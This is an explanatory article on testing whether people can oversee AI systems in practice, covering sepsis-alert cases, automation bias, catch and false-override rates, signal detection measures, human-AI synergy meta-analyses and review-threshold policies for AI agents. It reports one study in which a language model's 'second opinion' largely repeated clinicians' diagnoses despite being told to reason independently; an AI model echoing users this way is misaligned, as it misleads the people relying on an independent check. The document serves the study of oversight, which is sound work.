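# Testing whether people can oversee AI systems in practice, before and after deployment

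## What is tested, and why the person and the AI are tested together

Human oversight of AI means that a person, the overseer, checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. Hospitals, police forces, recruiters and carmakers all use it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems classed as high-risk. Whether oversight works is an empirical question. A competent person and an accurate system can still perform badly together, so a test has to cover them as a pair, under the conditions in which they will work.

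A case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, shows how much depends on those conditions. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the nurse Adam Hart describes helping out in the emergency department when the computer system flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered a different treatment.

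The same nurse and algorithm could work together under a different arrangement. The alert might appear only after Hart has examined the patient and recorded his own view, so that he compares it with a judgement he has already made. But Euronews (2025) reports that hospital systems sometimes direct nurses' care before the nurses have evaluated the patient. Hart might also work at a remote monitoring desk, where he could see the same score but not the catheter.

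He might also lack the power to refuse. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis in California, faced a sepsis alert she thought was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, she said that overriding it would have required a physician's approval and that she risked discipline if she was wrong. She drew the blood, and the result was negative. The hospital says such protocols are recommendations that nurses may depart from. In a test of oversight, what Beebe believed she could do matters as much as what the policy allowed.

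Hart might have thirty patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false positives, but bedside staff must evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk.

Each of these variants is a different human-AI configuration, meaning an arrangement of an AI system and the people working with it. The configuration determines who sees what and when, and what authority, time and staffing they have. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term in its AI Risk Management Framework for arrangements ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual, including systems that defer to an expert or supply an additional opinion. Its later guidance on generative AI uses the term more narrowly, for the risks that arise when people and systems interact badly.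 A test result from one configuration may not hold for another. If nurses catch most wrong alerts when they examine the patient first, that is weak evidence that they would do so on a ward where the alert comes first.

The order in which the person and the AI give their opinions can even change what the AI contributes. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work on diagnoses with a language model that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Accuracy was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. The three-point difference is weak evidence for preferring one order. A later analysis of 58 of the cases, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, was more revealing. The model's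 output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, but in only 3% when it went first, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. Testing the model alone could not have shown that much of its "second opinion" repeated the clinician's.

### What overseers do

"Human in the loop" usually means an overseer who approves each output before it takes effect, such as a radiologist who signs off an AI-drafted report. An overseer "on the loop" watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, like the safety driver in a self-driving car. A reviewer examines finished work, perhaps only a sample or the decisions that someone has contested. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg draws these distinctions in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar. She adds that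 the AI Act's concept is narrower, because it concerns people who can intervene while the system is in use.

The roles tend to fail in different ways. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs may stop reading them, someone who watches an uneventful screen may stop paying attention, and a reviewer may find an error only after it has caused harm. A test of how well people perform one role is therefore weak evidence of how well they would perform another.

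Roles also do not correspond one-to-one with people. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that a radiologist can be the system's user and its overseer at the same time, while a clinical safety officer reviews weeks of pooled results for signs that the system is getting worse. When one person holds two roles, they can conflict. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the example of a personnel manager who must guard against unfair rankings and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people the system ranked lower.

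### Four conditions, and the questions they give a tester

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if that person has access to the relevant information, power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Tests can check for each of these conditions.

For access to information, the test is whether this person, with what they can see and the time they have, can tell a wrong output from a right one. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the information was there, whether the overseer noticed it, and whether they read it correctly, which helps locate a fault. Hart had the catheter in front of him, noticed it, and knew what it meant for the fluids. At the remote desk he would not have had that information, and more training would not have helped him.

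To test the overseer's power, the tester checks what happens to a case after the overseer says no, and whether it happens in time. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Some real examples are subtler. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers had formal authority to override it. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Inspecting the software would not have revealed these obstacles, because the override function itself worked.

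Self-control here means the ability to stay attentive and to carry out what one has decided. One test of it is whether the overseer still reacts in the last hour of a dull shift. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The driver would probably have passed a ten-minute trial in which something happened every minute.

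The last condition is intentions, meaning whether people in this job want to catch the errors under the targets and managers they really have. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records and sent out debt notices, staff were supposed to review the notices. EDPS says they failed to because performance targets rewarded volume. The same paper describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones, and put their company's interests ahead of fairness. People who know they are in a study of error-catching will try to catch errors, so I think this condition would be harder to test than the other three together if there weren't a fairly plain remedy, which is to keep the real targets in place during the test.

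Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of each condition. The four questions can therefore show where a configuration is weak, but they do not set a pass mark. They are also easy to reduce to a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, give examples of items a checklist might contain, such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI and whether there is a stop button. An auditor could tick both items at a job centre where no overseer has ever overridden the system. They also describe an empirical test, in which overseers monitor a system for a set time and testers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Such tests require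 money and research expertise, and the results may not carry over to another setting. They suggest combining the two approaches, using empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt.

### Why good parts do not guarantee a good whole

A person and an AI working together do worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, so testing them separately can overstate how well the pair will do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to gather 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set, and found the same pattern. Pairs beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. The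 second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Results also varied so widely that the average predicts little about any one workplace.

Whether a person and an AI do better together than the stronger of the two does alone depends largely on which one is stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, pairs scored 0.46 standard deviations above the person alone when the person was stronger, and 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so people introduced four more errors per hundred cases than they corrected.

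Oversight has not necessarily failed when a person and an AI together perform worse than the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues separate three aims of increasing difficulty: taking over when the system breaks down, detecting its errors, and performing better together than either could alone. The meta-analyses address the third aim. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy but reliably stops the rare disastrous output may be well worth having, and an average over all cases would hide that benefit.

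Testing the person and the AI separately is misleading because the person judges cases differently with the AI than without it. A judge who sees a high reoffending score becomes more alert to whatever in the file agrees with it, an effect called anchoring. The AI's influence can also help. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what clinicians had done, though this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians complex written cases and varied the form of the advice. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

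| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Nobody would have predicted that physicians who scored 47.1% without advice would score 56.3% with a recommendation that itself scored 31.8%. The researchers had thought looser formats might protect physicians from bad advice by leaving them more room to reason, but physicians did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the list of things to avoid. Its lead over no advice was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that poor advice helps, though it suggests a plausible mechanism. Physicians who saw one recommendation copied it more often than chance agreement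 would explain, whether it was good or poor. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away in fluid or drug dose, and those plans were often better. A few wrote that the advice made them reconsider the patient, and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It often starts as a reasonable choice to attend to other work when a system is nearly always right, and the habit gets stronger each time nothing goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues cite the psychologists' term for this, "learned carelessness". A more reliable AI may therefore leave its overseer worse at catching the errors that remain.

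Expertise offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced readers were susceptible too. Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In the 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. But in a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, also described by the EDPS, wrong recommendations with simple, readable explanations lowered accuracy. Both results could occur if explanations make people more willing to follow the AI. That would help on average where the AI is mostly right, but do harm when it is wrong, which is when the overseer is needed.

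Under-reliance means rejecting good advice without good reason. Some experts distrust AI from the start, and others come to distrust it through experience. Beebe's unit at UC Davis tried a chest-worn sensor that gave vague alerts, and she told Scientific American that she often followed up on alarms and found nothing. The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Staff who have had that experience may well discount the next system's alerts, including the correct ones.

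A test needs to include both right and wrong outputs, because an overseer who rejects everything will be correct whenever the AI is wrong. A nurse who ignored every sepsis alert, for example, would also have correctly refused the fluids in Henderson. The test should therefore measure two rates separately. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects.

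### The order of testing

Tests can range from cheap ones that harm no one to expensive ones with real consequences. A prototype, which may be only a mocked-up screen, exposes design faults before anyone has built the system. In a scenario test, real operators work through prepared cases, some with planted errors, so the testers know which outputs were wrong. In silent running, the AI works on live cases, but nobody who acts on them sees its outputs. This measures how often the AI errs on real cases, but not how well the overseer performs. Limited live use adds real workload and interruptions while exposing few people to the consequences. A randomised trial compares outcomes with and without the configuration, so testers can attribute the difference to it. Monitoring in service picks up later changes in the AI, the caseload or the overseer's habits. A software update or a change of staff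 may be reason to go back a stage or two. How often to repeat the tests is still an open question, as Langer and colleagues acknowledge.

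## How to measure whether oversight works

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm from an AI system less likely and less severe, and EDPS asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". But harm is hard to count in a test because it may be rare, slow to appear or impossible to observe. For example, a bank may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Testers therefore mostly record what overseers do with each output and compare it with what the overseers should have done.

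### The two-by-two table

An output is right or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it. That gives four possible results.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Overseer rejects | False override | Caught error |

Three rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- catch rate = caught errors ÷ all wrong outputs
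- false override rate = false overrides ÷ all right outputs
- override rate = all rejections ÷ all outputs

Much of the research literature uses different terms for the same cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The over-reliance rate is therefore one minus the catch rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false override rate.

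The override rate is the easiest of the three to obtain, because an organisation can calculate it from its logs without finding out which outputs were wrong. It is also the least informative. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An attentive overseer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and 38 of the 950 right ones, an override rate of 6.8%. An overseer who has stopped reading and rejects 6.8% of outputs at random has the same override rate, but catches only about 3 of the 50 wrong outputs on average.

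| | Attentive overseer | Random overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 50 | 30 | about 3 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 950 | 38 | about 65 |
| Override rate | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 6.8% |
| False override rate | 4% | 6.8% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 44% | 5% |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these two people apart. The rate also shifts when the AI changes, even if the overseer does not. If a better version of the system is wrong in only 5 of 1,000 cases, and the attentive overseer still catches 60% of errors and rejects 4% of correct outputs, the override rate drops to 4.3%. Only about 7% of those rejections are justified, and colleagues may well start to see the overseer as a nuisance.

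Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which outputs were wrong. Testers can plant the errors themselves, but an organisation with a system in service has to estimate the rate from audits. The result is also less precise than the size of the test suggests, because only the wrong outputs count towards it. The attentive overseer saw 1,000 cases, but only 50 had wrong outputs, so the 95% confidence interval for the 60% catch rate runs from about 46% to 72%.

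### Sensitivity and criterion

Catch rate alone doesn't measure skill, because an overseer who rejects everything catches 100% of errors. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people distinguish wrong outputs from right ones and how readily they reject outputs when unsure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed it in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* as a framework for studying how overseers detect errors.

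The usual model assumes that every output looks more or less suspicious to the overseer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so some right outputs look worse than some wrong ones. The overseer rejects anything beyond a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise at all. The criterion, written c, gives the position of the threshold. Testers calculate both from the two rates:

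d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false override rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.04) is about −1.75. The attentive overseer therefore has a d′ of 0.25 + 1.75 = 2.0 and a criterion of 0.75. The random overseer's two rates are equal, so d′ is zero, and the criterion is about 1.5. A positive criterion here means that the overseer is reluctant to reject. The sign depends on which response the researchers count as "yes", so readers have to check it in each paper. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a positive value means that the person tends to reject the AI's advice.

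In a small test, an overseer may catch all five planted errors. The catch rate is then 1, and z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers tests of how well candidates check AI-assisted work, recommends a standard correction that adds one half to each count. Five out of five becomes 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92, and z is then 1.4. Fifty out of fifty becomes 50.5 ÷ 51, or 0.99, with a z of 2.3. Two perfect records can thus produce quite different values of d′ because one test was longer, which is a good reason to publish the raw counts too.

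The theory also assumes that someone can say which outputs are wrong. Testers may only need a better scan to identify a misread one, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that they must choose a standard of fairness before they can identify unfair outputs. The same ranking of job applicants might be fair by a standard that requires the same share of men and women to get interviews, but unfair by one that requires equally qualified applicants to have equal chances. An overseer could have a high catch rate by one standard and a low one by the other.

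### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting a wrong output helps only if something better takes its place. In a yes/no decision, rejecting an output reverses it, which corrects a wrong answer but turns a right answer into an error. The attentive overseer would then correct 30 errors and introduce 38, leaving 58 errors (the 20 missed and the 38 new ones), compared with 50 if nobody had checked. An overseer with good sensitivity and a catch rate of 60% would therefore have made the decisions worse.

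Suppose that each rejected case goes to a colleague who reviews it afresh and is right 90% of the time. Of the 68 rejected cases, about 7 end up wrong. Adding the 20 missed errors gives 27, roughly half as many as the AI would have made alone. The AI was right in 38 of the 68 rejected cases, or 56%, so the colleague has to be right more often than that for rejections to reduce errors. For the random overseer's rejections, the colleague would have to be right more than 95% of the time, because those cases are no harder than the rest.

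A test should therefore follow each rejected case to its final answer. Otherwise the tester can't tell which of the overseer's false overrides led to new errors and which only caused a delay because the fresh look corrected them.

### How readily an overseer should reject

The attentive overseer's trouble with yes/no decisions comes from the criterion, not from a lack of skill. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold as a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the overseer's impression would be if the output were wrong than if it were right. In the version in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, slightly simplified, the overseer should reject when that ratio exceeds

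β* = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false override ÷ cost of a missed error)

With 950 right outputs and 50 wrong ones, the first term is 19. If both mistakes are equally bad, the overseer should reject an output only when the evidence favours "wrong" by at least 19 to 1. For an overseer with a d′ of 2.0, this corresponds to a criterion of about 1.5. They would catch 16 of the 50 errors and reject about 6 right outputs, so their yes/no decisions would contain 40 errors, fewer than the AI's 50. But if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false override, the best threshold falls to 1. The same person would then catch 42 errors and wrongly reject about 150 right outputs.

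A catch rate of 32% and one of 84% can each be best for the same overseer, depending on how bad a missed error is relative to a false override. A minimum catch rate that ignores this is arbitrary. The attentive overseer's actual threshold is about 4.5, which would be right if a missed error were roughly four times as bad as a false override. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a compatible result from a model of advice-taking. In that model, leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate, while a neutral stance is best when they are about equal.

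Interface design can unintentionally shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the 1.16 of the group without AI, while the fifth group's stayed close to that level.

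A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error, so the results bear on oversight only indirectly. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, and for a forensic analyst matching suspects to files it would mean more false accusations. In cancer screening, where a missed case is usually worse than a second appointment, the same shift might be welcome. Benk and Miller also found that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the bias. Their participants were lay people who solved 20 puzzles each, so a study of professionals would be needed to establish that conclusion.

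### Comparing the combination with its parts

Testers can compare a person and an AI working together with the person alone, with the AI alone, or with whichever of the two is better. The comparison with the person alone measures what the AI adds. The comparison with the AI alone measures what the overseer adds, and for oversight that is usually the question. Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement on the person alone "human augmentation", and reserve "synergy" for a combination that beats both:

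augmentation = combined score − person's score

synergy = combined score − the higher of the person's and the AI's scores

Their 2024 paper describes an experiment in which people classified pictures of birds. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points. In the example given earlier, the same experimenters used the same interface and an equally accurate AI, but the task was spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so augmentation was 14 points, but the two together scored 4 points below the AI alone. A report that gave only augmentation would make the hotel review experiment look more successful than the bird experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which means they have a higher d′ in the terms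 used above.

That meta-analysis is now mainly of historical interest because it covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on systems that classified or predicted rather than generated text. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. They scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two on choices between fixed options, and 0.19 higher on open-ended tasks such as writing, though that gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results do apply to the arrangement that most oversight rules assume.

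The 2026 update on generative AI is the best current synthesis, but its shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outliers, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which hints that having a person check everything the AI does may not be the best use of their time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

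There is less evidence in medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Two of them measured diagnostic or interpretive accuracy, and their pooled estimate was that clinicians with a language model were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without one. The confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model did.

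A model's solo score is also a poor guide to how much it will help people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) compared two older language models, the small Llama-3.1-8B and the much stronger GPT-4o. Working with Llama raised people's performance by 16 percentage points on average, and working with GPT-4o raised it by 24. The gap between the models was much smaller when they worked with people than when they worked alone. People working with GPT-4o also outperformed GPT-4o alone, so the average shortfall in the meta-analyses is not inevitable.

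Comparing a combination of a person and an AI with whichever partner scored better can make the combination look worse than it is. Suppose the person and the AI are each truly right 70% of the time, and a tester measures each on 100 cases. One will usually score higher by chance, and the higher of the two scores will average about 72.6%. A combination that is also truly right 70% of the time will then appear about 2.6 points worse, on average. This bias may account for some of the shortfall reported in small experiments, but it explains little where the AI was far ahead. A tester can avoid it by using one set of cases to decide which partner is better and another for the comparison.

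### Time, workload and awareness

Overseers can prevent harm only if the time to detect an error plus the time to intervene is shorter than the time before the error causes harm. Time to detect runs from when the error occurs until the overseer notices it, and time to intervene runs from then until the overseer's action takes effect. Average reaction times can mislead because they leave out people who never reacted. If seven of ten safety drivers brake after 1.5 seconds and the other three never brake, the mean reaction time is still 1.5 seconds. The share of errors that overseers stopped in time is a safer figure to report.

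The measured delay also depends on when timing starts. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of software agents. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median gap of two-thirds of the run. A tester who started timing at the visible failure would miss most of the delay. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the fault. No human overseers took part, so these figures don't show how people would have done, but they do illustrate why a test should record noticing, acting and fixing separately.

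For routine checking, extra time is mainly a drawback. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took 28.9 seconds per decision with a bare recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. The difference adds up to five and a half hours over 1,000 cases, and accuracy did not differ significantly. AI help does not reliably save time either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled three clinical studies and found a difference of 0.4 minutes, with an interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

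The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate the mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration of a task, and how well they think they performed. The simplest version averages the six ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers use it widely because it takes a couple of minutes and works for almost any job. But a low score is ambiguous in a test of oversight, because the random overseer in the example above would probably report a low workload too. Testers can interpret the score only alongside the catch rate. A lower workload is an improvement if the catch rate stays the same, but if the catch rate also falls, people may just have stopped checking.

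Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Gaube and colleagues consider it necessary when a person must safely take control from a failing system. Testers can measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking factual questions, such as which patient's blood pressure is falling. They score the answers against the facts, so the result does not depend on how aware people believe they are. The drawback is that participants learn from the questions what to watch for after the pause.

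### What trust questionnaires can predict

In many studies, people rate how much they trust the system. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reproduces a widely used twelve-item scale from 2000, with statements such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid" and "The automated decision aid is dependable". All twelve items are about the machine or the respondent's feelings towards it, and none is about whether the respondent could recognise a wrong output.

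*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, reports that scores on both the twelve-item scale and a three-item version changed when experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy. The short version also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The review concludes, however, that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgement.

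People can trust an AI system too little as well as too much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), each participant made 30 decisions with an AI system, and offering decision aids when trust was low or high reduced inappropriate reliance. But someone who comes to trust a system more may accept more of its advice, both right and wrong. In that case, the criterion shifts while d′ stays the same. If the attentive overseer moved from a criterion of 0.75 to 1.5, the catch rate would fall from 60% to about 32% and the false override rate from 4% to under 1%. Testers can therefore use trust ratings to detect that people have become more inclined to accept outputs, but the ratings are weak evidence of whether people can tell good outputs from bad.

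Raees and Papangelis come to a similar view after reviewing 22 experiments. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using agreement with the AI as a measure of reliance, since the person might have given the same answer without it. Recording the person's answer before and after the advice would show what the advice changed, but it would also change the configuration being tested, because the person would commit to a view before seeing the AI's. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used novices, so it is largely unknown how these measures work with professionals.

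### How much review a system needs

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for deciding how many cases people must check when they do not have time to check everything. An organisation first sets a reliability target for the person and the AI together. The procedure then looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target, and tests that policy on cases not used to choose it.

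Their demonstration used an audit of hospital records. An AI agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. If the confidence is above a threshold, the organisation accepts the answer, and otherwise a clinician reviews the case. The reliability of the whole is

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

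The researchers ran 16 systems on 750 cases, using half to set each threshold and half to test it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If clinicians are right in 90% of the cases they review, overall accuracy is about 86% with Sonnet 5 (0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90) and about 83% with GPT-5.4 (0.608 × 0.782 + 0.392 × 0.90).

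Both results are well above 76%, partly because the researchers required the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the target, as a safety margin. This excluded GLM-5.2, which needed review in only 10.9% of cases and reached an estimated 76.2%, but had a lower bound of 72.5%. The overshoot also makes comparisons at a single target rather noisy. Some systems state only a few levels of confidence, so a small change in the threshold moves a large block of cases into review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could qualify only if clinicians reviewed every case.

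The weak point in READY is its assumption that review succeeds 90% of the time. No clinician reviewed any of the cases for the study, and the cases that reach a reviewer are those the agent was least sure about, which may be hard for people too. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that Sonnet 5 would still qualify if review succeeded 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need at least 81%, so reviewers who are right 75% of the time would be good enough for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.4. The assumption also means that no policy could exceed 90%, and at a target of 85%, every system already needed review in more than 90% of cases. READY uses benchmark results to estimate how much staff time review would take, but someone still has to measure how often the reviewers are right.

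### Why averages miss rare, severe failures

The measures so far weight all errors equally. Suppose 48 of the AI's 50 errors are minor, each doing one unit of harm, and 2 are severe, each doing 500. One overseer catches 30 minor errors and neither severe one. Another catches 28 minor errors and both severe ones. Both catch 60% of the errors, and if they also make the same number of false overrides, they have the same d′. But the errors the first overseer misses do 1,018 units of harm, and those the second misses do 20.

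Testers can deal with part of this by defining severe errors in advance and reporting a separate catch rate for them. READY lets an organisation add a limit on severe errors to its reliability target, although the hospital audit used only the target. The limit could be a maximum probability for a specified severe event, or a cap on the average loss in the worst cases, known as conditional value at risk. For the worst 1% of the 1,000 cases above, that average is about 101 units for the overseer who missed both severe errors and 1 unit for the overseer who caught them.

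No formula makes up for having too few severe errors to test on. If an overseer catches two out of two severe errors, the true catch rate could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the true rate is at least 95%, the overseer would have to catch 59 severe errors in a row. If severe errors occur naturally in two of every 1,000 cases, finding 59 would take nearly 30,000 cases.

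## Prototypes: finding design faults before the system is built

In a prototype test of oversight, people who know the job try to spot and correct an AI system's errors, using a mock-up of the screen or recorded outputs from an existing model. Measuring what share of errors people catch requires many known errors, but a dozen people with a paper sketch can discover that a screen leaves out something they need. In the "Wizard of Oz" method, a hidden person does some of the work intended for the software, such as answering the operator's questions live or preparing highlights and warnings in advance.

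*Team decision making in designing software for joint cognitive systems* (Flach et al.) describes prototypes that become more realistic over a project, from rough sketches to wireframes (simple screen layouts) to interactive versions. The paper adds that people often struggle to describe how they do their work, so it helps to show them something concrete. A nurse asked what she checks after a sepsis alert might not mention kidney function, but she might notice immediately that the mock-up has no place for it.

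### A design is a hypothesis

David Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, described new technology as a kind of experiment on the workplace and urged designers to think like experimenters. In the cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms he had studied, people rarely used new machines as the designers intended. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, treated every claim about how a tool will change people's work as a hypothesis and noted that such claims are "often quite wrong". The usual mistake, which Woods calls the Substitution Myth, is to assume that a machine can take over one part of a job without changing the rest.

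Suppose a designer adds a confidence score to each exam answer that an AI has graded. The hypothesis is that graders will spend their time on the answers with low confidence scores and catch more errors. The hypothesis fails if graders ignore the score, or if they trust it so much that they miss the AI's high-confidence mistakes. Workarounds also count against the hypothesis. Woods points out that people adapt to clumsy tools because they are still responsible for the results, and that this hides the problems from designers, who later blame failures on human error. A tester who sees a grader copying scores onto a notepad should therefore record a design fault, even if the grading gets done.

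A design can also fail because of what managers do with it. Woods describes a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. He quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War which found that equipment meant to ease operators' burden almost always led commanders to ask more of them. If the confidence score halves the time graders need and the department then doubles their load, graders will not take the extra care the designer predicted. No mock-up session would reveal this, so the designer should state the expected caseload as part of the hypothesis.

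### One session, step by step

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for better ways to show people what a software agent has done. Their agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots. They ran three rounds with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The second and third rounds used the Wizard of Oz method.

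To choose cases, the researchers took web research questions from an existing benchmark, preferring ones that nobody could check from a single screenshot, and ran the real agent on them. They then picked a mixture of right and wrong answers. Two-thirds of the answers were wrong in the second round, and half were wrong in the third.

Next the researchers made by hand the summaries, highlights and check marks that software would eventually need to produce. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the mock-up showed it as met too. Otherwise the mock-up would have reflected the researchers' own knowledge of where the errors were. They still chose what to highlight, perhaps more skilfully than software would, and they acknowledge that an automated version would need its own test.

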